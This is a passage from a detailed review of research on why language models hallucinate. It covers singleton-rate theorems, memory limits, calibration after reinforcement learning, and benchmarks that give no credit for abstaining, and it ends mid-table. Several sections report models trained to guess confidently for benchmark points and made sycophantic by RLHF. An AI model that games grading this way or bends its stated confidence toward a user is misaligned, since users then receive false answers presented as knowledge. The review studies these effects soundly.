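The simple method memorises every birthday in the training data, so it makes no mistakes about those people. For everyone else, it picks a date at random whenever natural text would give one, and 364 out of 365 of those dates are wrong. An overall error rate of 20% therefore combines perfect accuracy on the first group with almost none on the second. The 20% figure also applies only if users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people would get far more errors.

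Singletons matter here only as an estimate of how much is missing from the training data. The simple method correctly answers questions about people it has seen once, but real models may get those questions wrong for reasons related to memory, which the theorem does not cover.

In the theorem's setting, the problem does not disappear even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know". A model that imitates text abstains on each question as often as the text does. Those abstentions reflect what the writers knew, so copying them does not teach the model to abstain where it lacks information itself.

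Country capitals are at the opposite extreme. Each appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and Theorem 3 sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. The theorem therefore accounts for the contrast between famous and obscure facts without assuming any flaw in the model's design or its data.

This argument does not account for every error about obscure subjects. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and indexes list them again, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because models, unlike a database of titles, represent such facts poorly. They illustrate this with trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model has to finish "She lost it and was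 completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

The theorem also applies better to birthdays than to many other details. A basketball player's name may hint at the player's birthplace, and a model can use such hints to beat random guessing. Kalai and Vempala likewise exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit.

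### Tests on small models

Researchers can rarely measure the singleton rate of a commercial model because its developer does not publish the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Miao and Kearns instead trained their own models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each training example was a film record with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more, and they counted any generated record that did not match a real film as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theorem,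 which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

They then trained small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 artificial biographies, each with seven details, including a birth date, a home town and an employer. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination.

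The theorem also allows a model to hallucinate less by matching its training text less closely. Miao and Kearns tested this on the smallest T5 model, using training data with a singleton rate of about 28%. They trained the model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model more likely to write about facts it had learned well, and so less likely to guess.

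The 40% reduction is of limited help to someone who asks about a particular obscure person, because it applies to free writing, where no prompt fixes the subject. When the researchers asked for a specific detail, the model's error rate stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while a normally trained model's error rate kept falling slowly. The result also depends on the model's design. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

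The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination in simple settings, but they cover small models and highly structured facts. They are also not entirely independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and employers that match those of Adam Kalai and Santosh S. Vempala.

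### Models that give up generative calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a lack of generative calibration is not enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They use two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

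Suppose at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, and a model gives unseen statements 20% of its probability. If it spreads the 20% widely, nearly all of it goes to false statements. If it concentrates the 20% on one statement, that statement has at least a 99.9% chance of being false. In both cases, the expected hallucination rate is at least 19.98%. More training data does not change this as long as the model still gives unseen statements 20% of its probability and true statements remain equally rare among them.

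In Das and Srivastava's theorem, a statement is a fact if it could appear in the source of the training data and a hallucination if it could not. This definition is narrow, since a true sentence missing from that source would count as a hallucination. They tested the idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each new text could pass as a review, and the failure rate closely followed the innovation rate. That is weak evidence about factual questions, because a text can be a plausible review without being true.

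The result does not apply to a model that responds "I don't know" instead of making a new statement, because such a model does not innovate, provided that the phrase appears in its training data. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even in models that innovate. They assume that the model gets no such feedback, but post-training can provide it.

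### Arguments from computability and from indifference to truth

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach a broader conclusion. They number every model of a certain kind and every possible question, then define the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on. This technique, called diagonalisation, guarantees that every model on the list makes at least one error. A similar construction gives each model infinitely many errors. Both results hold whatever the model's design or training data. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the argument and add problems that no computer program can solve in every case, such as determining whether a given program will ever stop running. They conclude that hallucination is intrinsic to language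 models.

Errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare in practice. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but hardly anyone asks one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonalisation result but prove that the probability of meeting such an error can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. Their proof does not help with birthdays missing from the data, which they leave out of their analysis. But it shows that diagonalisation cannot explain why models fail on obscure subjects in particular. Another weakness of the diagonalisation argument is its definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the one correct answer, so "I don't know" would usually count as a hallucination. Mohsin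 and colleagues concede that a model can refuse without stating anything false when they write that refusing to answer an unsolvable question "reveals incompleteness".

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, makes a philosophical version of the argument. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In his distinction, reproduced in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and what he says may be true. Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots fit this description because they cannot be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that merely looks like a claim about the world. The pretraining objective does reward likely text whether or not it is true. But that applies equally to a correct statement about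 Einstein's birthday and a false one about a stranger's, so it cannot explain why errors concentrate on obscure subjects. A system with no concern for truth can also still carry information about what is true. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers identified hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions.

### What changes when a model can abstain

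Kalai and his co-authors hold that only base models have to hallucinate, although their theorems are the strongest support for the claim that models must sound equally sure about everything. Kalai and Vempala suggested post-training as a remedy in their original paper.

A model can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem. Suppose, for example, that a model has memorised every birthday in its training data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. Suppose also that natural text always gives a date, and that 20% of questions concern people missing from the data. The model makes no errors. All of its responses lie above the probability threshold, but only 80% of the responses in natural text do, so δ is 20 percentage points. Theorem 3 subtracts δ from the singleton rate, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero.

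This model has poor generative calibration because it outputs "I don't know" where natural text would give a date. But its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, since every answer it gives is right and it gives none where it has no information. When Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, they mean this mismatch with natural text, not a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

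Existing post-training has not always produced such a model. Kalai and Vempala reprint two charts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a 2023 model, that compare its confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. They caution that the charts measure something different from generative calibration, but the charts do show that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training with reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

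The theorem classifies every response as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. It has no category for a hedged guess such as "possibly 21 August, but I have no record of it", and the proof does not rule out a model learning to write such guesses.

The claim about errors still holds. If a model has no source to consult, post-training cannot give it an arbitrary fact that the training text lacks, and a base model that imitates its text closely will fill many such gaps with false details. The sampling argument implies that a base model will usually state those details without hedging. Post-training may still change that tone, because it can teach a model to write in ways that its original text did not.

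But a model can abstain in the right places only if it can tell which questions it can answer. The memorising model in the example does this by checking a list, which a neural network doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues argue in their general summary that recognising ignorance can still be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

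## The case that limited memory makes some errors look like knowledge

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always answer "I don't know". Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model with limited memory cannot abstain reliably. To abstain in the right places, it has to store a record of which facts it has learned, and that record also takes up memory. If the record is too small, the model cannot distinguish some false statements from facts it has learned.

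Guo and Li's argument is the strongest version of the view that confident errors come from how models store text, because it holds even if the training text leaves nothing out. The singleton-rate argument concerns facts missing from that text. Guo and Li instead treat every statement the model has not seen as false, so the model only has to recognise what it has seen, without guessing about gaps in its training.

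### Recognising a fact with too little memory

Guo and Li imagine a huge collection of plausible statements, of which a small random sample are facts. A model learns the facts, then scores any statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. No pattern separates facts from falsehoods, so the model can rely only on memory. In one experiment, the facts were 15,145 strings of 15 random letters. An exact record of which strings were facts would take about 58 bits (0s or 1s) per string, so any smaller record must sometimes be wrong.

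A Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, is a deliberately inexact record of a list of items. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses formulas called hash functions to convert the item into several positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, the program finds its positions the same way and accepts it if all of those bits are 1. Items on the list always pass, but another item can also pass if the listed items happen to have set all of its bits. Databases use these filters to avoid searching a disk for records that aren't there, since an occasional wasted search does little harm.

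The best possible filter needs log₂(1/ε) bits per item for a false acceptance rate of ε, however long the items are. Three bits per item give a rate of 1/2³, or 12.5%, and seven bits give 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. Bloom's design needs about 44% more bits than this minimum, according to Limasset in *ZOR Filters*, so a 1% rate takes roughly 10 bits per item.

### Why a cutoff does not remove the errors

A Bloom filter answers only yes or no, but a language model can express degrees of confidence. If a model with limited memory gave doubtful statements middling confidence scores, users could ignore everything scored below, say, 80%. Theorem 4.1 in Guo and Li rules out such scoring for a model that makes the best use of its memory.

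The theorem grades scores by log-loss, which is also the usual measure of next-token prediction in pretraining. A score of x costs −ln x if the statement is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not. A score of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 on a fact and 2.3 on a falsehood, while a score of 0 on a fact costs infinitely much. Let ε_K be the average cost on facts and ε_N the average cost on non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, a model achieves these costs with the least memory by scoring as follows:

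- every fact gets x* = e^(−ε_K)
- a fraction q* of non-facts also get x*, where q* = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x*))
- all other non-facts get 0

This takes log₂(1/q*) bits per fact, the same formula as the best filter. With 3 bits per fact, 12.5% of non-facts get the same score as the facts. A cutoff below x* accepts all of those non-facts, and a cutoff above x* rejects every fact along with them.

Intermediate scores don't help. If only non-facts received such a score, it could be replaced by 0 without changing the score of any fact. To be useful, the score would have to go to some facts too, but Guo and Li prove that dividing the facts among several scores takes more memory for the same loss.

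A model can accept fewer falsehoods if it also rejects some facts. For yes-or-no decisions, Theorem 4.3 gives the least memory needed for any combination of these two kinds of error. With 3 bits per fact, a model can reach a false acceptance rate of 1% if it rejects about 40% of the facts it has seen. But the memory has to be allocated for this trade-off during training. If a model already gives the same score to all its facts and to 12.5% of non-facts, it can only reject members of that group at random, and would have to reject 92% of its facts to reach the same 1%.

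### A shared score can still be calibrated

The theorem limits how well a model can tell facts from falsehoods, but it doesn't rule out good calibration. The errors get the same confidence as the facts, but that confidence need not be too high. Suppose training uses 800 facts and 800 non-facts, and the model has 3 bits per fact. All 800 facts and 100 of the non-facts get the shared score, and the value that minimises log-loss is 800/900, or 89%. Since 89% of the statements with that score are facts, the model is well calibrated, even though it can't tell the 100 falsehoods from the 800 facts.

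The best shared score depends on the amount of memory and on how common falsehoods are in training:

| Memory per fact | Non-facts that get the shared score | Best score with equal numbers of facts and non-facts | Best score with nine non-facts per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 3 bits | 12.5% | 89% | 47% |
| 7 bits | 0.8% | 99% | 93% |

A model becomes overconfident when the mix of facts and falsehoods changes after training. If a model with 3 bits of memory per fact is trained on equal numbers of each and then tested on nine falsehoods for every fact, it still gives a score of 89%, but only 47% of the statements with that score are true. Training on the second mix would correct the score without adding memory.

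The theorem treats facts about famous and obscure subjects alike, but it applies to each group separately if the model can tell which group a statement belongs to. Suppose the model has 7 bits of memory for each famous fact and 1 bit for each obscure one, and sees equal numbers of facts and non-facts in both groups. Its best scores are 99% for the famous group and 67% for the obscure one. So limited memory doesn't force a model to sound equally sure about both groups, but it does limit how well the model can tell which of its statements about obscure subjects are correct.

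### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first trained very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to recognise the 15,145 random strings. Most non-facts scored near 0, but a visible group scored as high as the facts. The scores contained about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made, so the models used their memory nearly as efficiently as possible. In one departure from the theorem, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out when training gave little weight to facts.

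In one run, a model with one parameter per fact stored about 1.8 bits per fact. According to the theorem, a model with the same losses would give roughly a third of non-facts the same score as the facts. Giving facts four times as much weight reduced storage to about 1.6 bits per fact, so pushing a model to recognise every fact can leave it with less information for rejecting falsehoods.

They then adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They trained only added parameters, at most 208,896 of them. Across 12 runs, the scores contained 14–22% more information than the minimum. In one ISBN run, they contained 3.44 bits per fact, which corresponds to roughly one false ISBN in eight looking real.

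These experiments show that trained networks can come close to the theorem's optimum on the task it describes. In each experiment, the training examples included labeled falsehoods, and the model only had to judge whole statements. The experiments did not test whether a chatbot answering questions behaves the same way.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the theorem. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* does describe its explanation as one "under an idealized setting" in the full paper, but the abstract on the conference's website omits that phrase.

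### How far the assumptions hold

Real facts are often less random than the theorem requires, and a model can use hints, such as a player's name, to reject some false birthplaces without remembering anything about the player. The ISBN runs came no closer to the minimum than the runs with random numbers, but this doesn't show that patterns don't matter. Guo and Li gave the false ISBNs real prefixes and valid check digits, so knowing how ISBNs work was little help in rejecting them.

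A finished model has a fixed memory budget, but training can change it. Guo and Li expect further training on random facts to make a model use more memory for such facts. They also note that the limit no longer applies when a model can consult outside documents.

Log-loss matters because its penalty for scoring a fact 0 is infinite, so the best model never forgets a fact completely. The Brier score caps that penalty at 1, so forgetting some facts may be better. Pretraining uses log-loss, but to grade predictions of the next token rather than judgments of whether statements are true, and post-training can use other rewards. Changing the scoring rule would not remove the need for memory, because Theorem 3.1 sets a minimum number of bits per fact under almost any rule. That minimum grows as the scores of facts and non-facts move further apart.

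The theorem also assumes that the model reduces everything it remembers about a statement to one score. Extra checks, such as asking the model to review its answer, can recover information that this score left out, but not information missing from the model's parameters. Chatbots' stated confidence seems to leave out a lot. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, the consistency of the models' answers reflected doubt that their stated confidence did not, and a lack of memory cannot explain that part of their overconfidence.

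### Whether users' questions resemble the theorem's falsehoods

The theorem's non-facts are random statements that the model only has to accept or reject. Users more often ask open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and this can make errors much more common. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone who never appeared in the model's training data. All 365 dates then count as non-facts, and a model with 7 bits per fact accepts each one with a probability of 1/128. If the model checks every date and these errors are independent, it accepts about three dates on average, and at least one date for 94% of such people. A false acceptance rate below 1% could therefore leave the model with a convincing date for almost every such person.

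To reduce that 94% to 1%, the model would need about 15 bits per fact. It could use about 6.6 bits to check whether it has seen the person's name and 8.5 to store the date. Checking the name first would let it abstain on most unseen names without evaluating any dates.

Questions about invented terms are closer to the theorem's setting, because the terms resemble real ones but refer to nothing. But Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated far more often when Jung and Gonen asked what such terms meant than when they asked whether the terms existed. The model had the same memory in both tests, so limited memory alone can't explain the difference.

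### How much a model can store

Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how many bits a model has for each obscure fact. Researchers estimate total capacity by training models on random data and measuring how much they retain. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives the lowest figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, from tests of much smaller models on randomly labeled data.

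If these rates held for a model with a trillion parameters, which is a large extrapolation, it could store between 0.8 trillion and 3.6 trillion bits. At 7 bits each, that is enough to recognise between about 110 billion and 510 billion facts. But the same parameters also have to store grammar, reasoning and everything else the model learns. Guo and Li argue that training gives these priority because they reduce the loss more, and that obscure facts get only the capacity that is left. The true share is unknown, but if it were 1% of the total, the model would have less than 7 bits per fact once it had to recognise more than about 1 to 5 billion obscure facts.

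How much a model memorises depends on repetition as well as capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Obscure facts appear only a few times in ordinary training text, so a model may fail to learn them even when it has room for them.

Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 artificial profiles that fits this explanation. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on entities that appeared four times in training, and invented details where it failed. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store more than 1,200 bits per profile, probably far more than a profile needs. A model with 7.2 million parameters, or about 36 bits per profile, got almost all of these entities wrong. Guo and Li attribute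 both results to limited capacity. That is plausible for the smaller model, but the larger one was probably trained on these profiles too few times, and more training might have helped.

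## The case that training rewards cause the overconfidence

Missing data and limited memory can explain why a model gets obscure facts wrong, but not why it sounds sure of its answers, since a model can lack a fact and still make clear that it is guessing. Another view is that base models are fairly well calibrated, and that developers then train and test them in ways that reward guessing. If this is right, much of the calibration gap comes from decisions made after pretraining, and better training and testing could narrow it.

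### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported early evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly studied base models, but in a quick experiment they also tested a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This version looked very miscalibrated, which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

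Changing one number, the temperature, largely fixed the problem. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The same temperature, 2.5, worked on several independent tests. A single number can only correct a distortion that is much the same everywhere, so reinforcement learning had apparently exaggerated the differences between probabilities without erasing the information in them.

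A uniform distortion of this kind could produce a calibration gap by itself. Suppose a calibrated base model answers questions with four options. It gives its best option 90% on a well-known subject and 40% on an obscure one, and divides the rest evenly among the other three. If a temperature of 2.5 undoes the effect of reinforcement learning, that training must have raised each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled. This turns 90% into 99.9% and 40% into 65%. The best options are still right 90% and 40% of the time, so the model is now 10 points overconfident on the well-known subject and 25 points overconfident on the obscure one. Equal probabilities would not change, so the distortion matters most for facts the model partly knows.

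Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

The best-known example is GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and colleagues cite this example, as do Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who use OpenAI's 2023 report on the model as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while it improves accuracy.

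The questions used to test GPT-4, however, were multiple-choice. Pretraining directly adjusts the probability of the next token, so good calibration is least surprising when the whole answer is a single letter. Chhikara's tests also showed that providing answer options can by itself make a model look much better calibrated. People who ask a chatbot about an obscure person don't supply options, so the argument needs evidence from open-ended questions.

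### How predicting tokens can calibrate whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple provide the most detailed evidence of this kind. They studied semantic calibration, which means that a model's answer consistency matches its accuracy when answers with the same meaning count as one. They put five example questions and answers in each prompt, sampled 50 responses, and counted the model as right if its most common answer was correct. The model's confidence was the share of responses that gave that answer. If a model had no information about someone's birthday, the most common date would typically appear twice in 50 responses, a confidence of 4%.

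Nothing in pretraining explicitly asks for semantic calibration. To explain why it might arise anyway, Nakkiran and colleagues consider a base model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could improve by making its favourite answer less likely on all of these questions. Suppose it multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by the same factor, e^τ, and rescales the rest. With confidence c and accuracy a, its average log-loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, changes by

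ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, which is 0.1 here, so a slightly negative τ reduces the loss. The best value of τ lowers confidence to 60%. If confidence already equals accuracy, no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

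They prove only part of the rest of their explanation. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They argue that this adjustment is easy if the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. They prove that a small addition to such a model could make the adjustment, but not that training will produce that addition.

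They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, the trivia set TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Chhikara used. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and the more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

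The SimpleQA results matter most for obscure topics, because many of the benchmark's questions ask about little-known details. A calibrated model that gets few of these questions right must give varying answers to most of them when asked the same one repeatedly. Pretraining therefore leaves the model with usable information about its uncertainty, even on hard factual questions.

But that information is in the spread of 50 answers, and a user sees only one. Good calibration across all of SimpleQA could also hide calibration errors on particular groups of questions, as good overall calibration did when Chen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on birth dates.

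### Which kinds of training and reasoning break it

Many of the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. To see which part of post-training was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on examples of instructions and responses, and a version that had both this training and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

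Training on example responses uses log-loss, as pretraining does, but DPO does not. Although the comparison covers only one family of models, it suggests that post-training harms calibration when it changes what the model optimises, not simply by turning a base model into an assistant.

Rewarding right answers can have the same effect. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Log-loss is lowest if the model gives the two answers in those proportions, which makes it right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If each right answer earns a point, the model scores higher by always giving the likelier answer, which is right 60% of the time. Its answer consistency then rises to 100%, so repeated sampling no longer shows that the answer is uncertain.

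Nakkiran and colleagues see a similar difference between language models and image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about how many images the classifier labels correctly, and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise.

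Reasoning before answering also affected calibration, mainly in mathematics. On school-level problems, base models that wrote out their steps were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different one. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on competition problems.

This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer usually can't predict it in advance. As a further check, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

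The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may consistently repeat a popular false belief. They also tested only answer consistency and leave open whether the confidence a model states in words behaves the same way.

### Whether people reward a confident tone

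Human ratings could affect a model's tone more directly. Mohsin and colleagues write that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In RLHF, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and it learns the same preference. It can then give a plausible made-up answer a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

If raters do have this preference, it should do the most harm on obscure subjects. A rater will notice if a chatbot names the wrong capital of France, but would have to look up the birthplace of a minor basketball player. A rater who doesn't check may judge the answer by how convincing it sounds. Training would then reward a confident tone most reliably on the subjects where the model makes the most errors.

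The evidence for the preference itself is weaker than the evidence that post-training harms calibration. Mohsin and colleagues take the claim from an earlier paper and do not report ratings of their own. Jung and Gonen link invented answers to training that encourages models to respond when unsure, but they also rely on earlier work. The Mistral-7B comparison can't settle the question, because DPO may have harmed calibration through its mathematical objective, whatever tone the preferred responses had.

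Human feedback can also distort a model's confidence without always raising it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe how RLHF can make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence shifts to agree with the user's beliefs. They also report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right either way, so part of the overconfidence seems to come from the chat format.

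Preference training does not make every kind of falsehood more common. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters may recognise these more easily than a wrong date in an obscure biography.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They argue in their Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

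At least one possible response to any question has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. Every question has at least one response that would earn the point, so the chances of the various responses being right must add up to at least 1, and at least one response must have a chance above zero. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average. Guessing on 1,000 such questions would earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 false dates.

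If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and so end up favouring models that guess.

To find out how common this grading is, they examined four leaderboards, mostly using versions from June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each use their own. Of the ten benchmarks used across the four leaderboards, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know".

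| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and expert questions | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | None |
| Mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (Level 5) | None |
| Following instructions | IFEval | None |
| Repairing software | SWE-bench | None |
| Requests from real users | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Several benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers.

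Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues wrote. They caution that a low calibration error would not rule out hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero but still gives users false answers.

The survey shows what prominent tests reward, but not that those rewards caused the overconfidence. Six of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, coding or following instructions, so for these to contribute, a habit of guessing would have to carry over from those tasks to questions about obscure facts.

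Right-or-wrong grading is also a better explanation for why models guess than for why they sound confident when they do. A grader could accept "probably 21 August" as readily as "21 August", so a model would not necessarily lose points by hedging a specific answer. Kalai and colleagues say that tests should eventually cover hedged guesses too.

Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors are or were OpenAI employees. This matters because their explanation places part of the responsibility on public benchmarks, although companies such as OpenAI decide which scores to pursue and publish. The proof of Observation 1 does not depend on who wrote it, and anyone can rerun the experiments because the data and code are public.

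### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model should therefore answer when p exceeds 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Ordinary grading has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always the better choice.

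A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it simpler to understand.

No single penalty for errors suits every question. They point out that a wrong meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. They therefore propose "open rubrics", questions that state how the test will score errors. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want developers to add these instructions to established benchmarks, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

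### Two models with similar knowledge

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring. They then repeated the test, telling the models to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit. The table gives the results in percent.

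| Model | Scoring stated? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Yes, no penalty | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes, no penalty | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When the models weren't told how answers would be scored, o4-mini was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

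When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so the two models had similar knowledge of these subjects. Yet one had abstained on 63% of the questions and the other on 3%. A lack of stored facts can't explain that difference, so how often a model abstains can vary widely without much change in what it knows. Kalai and colleagues did not isolate the cause, since the two models may differ in many ways.

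GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen fairly well when to abstain. In the first test, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra ones were right. The model must therefore have had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

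The model still answered too often for a test that penalises errors. Even when it was free to abstain, it gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored below zero if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one.

### Four models with a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating how answers are scored would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They chose a simple consistency check, in which a model answers the same question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it responds "I don't know".

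They ran the test in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with all of SimpleQA. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Not stated, no penalty | Not stated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
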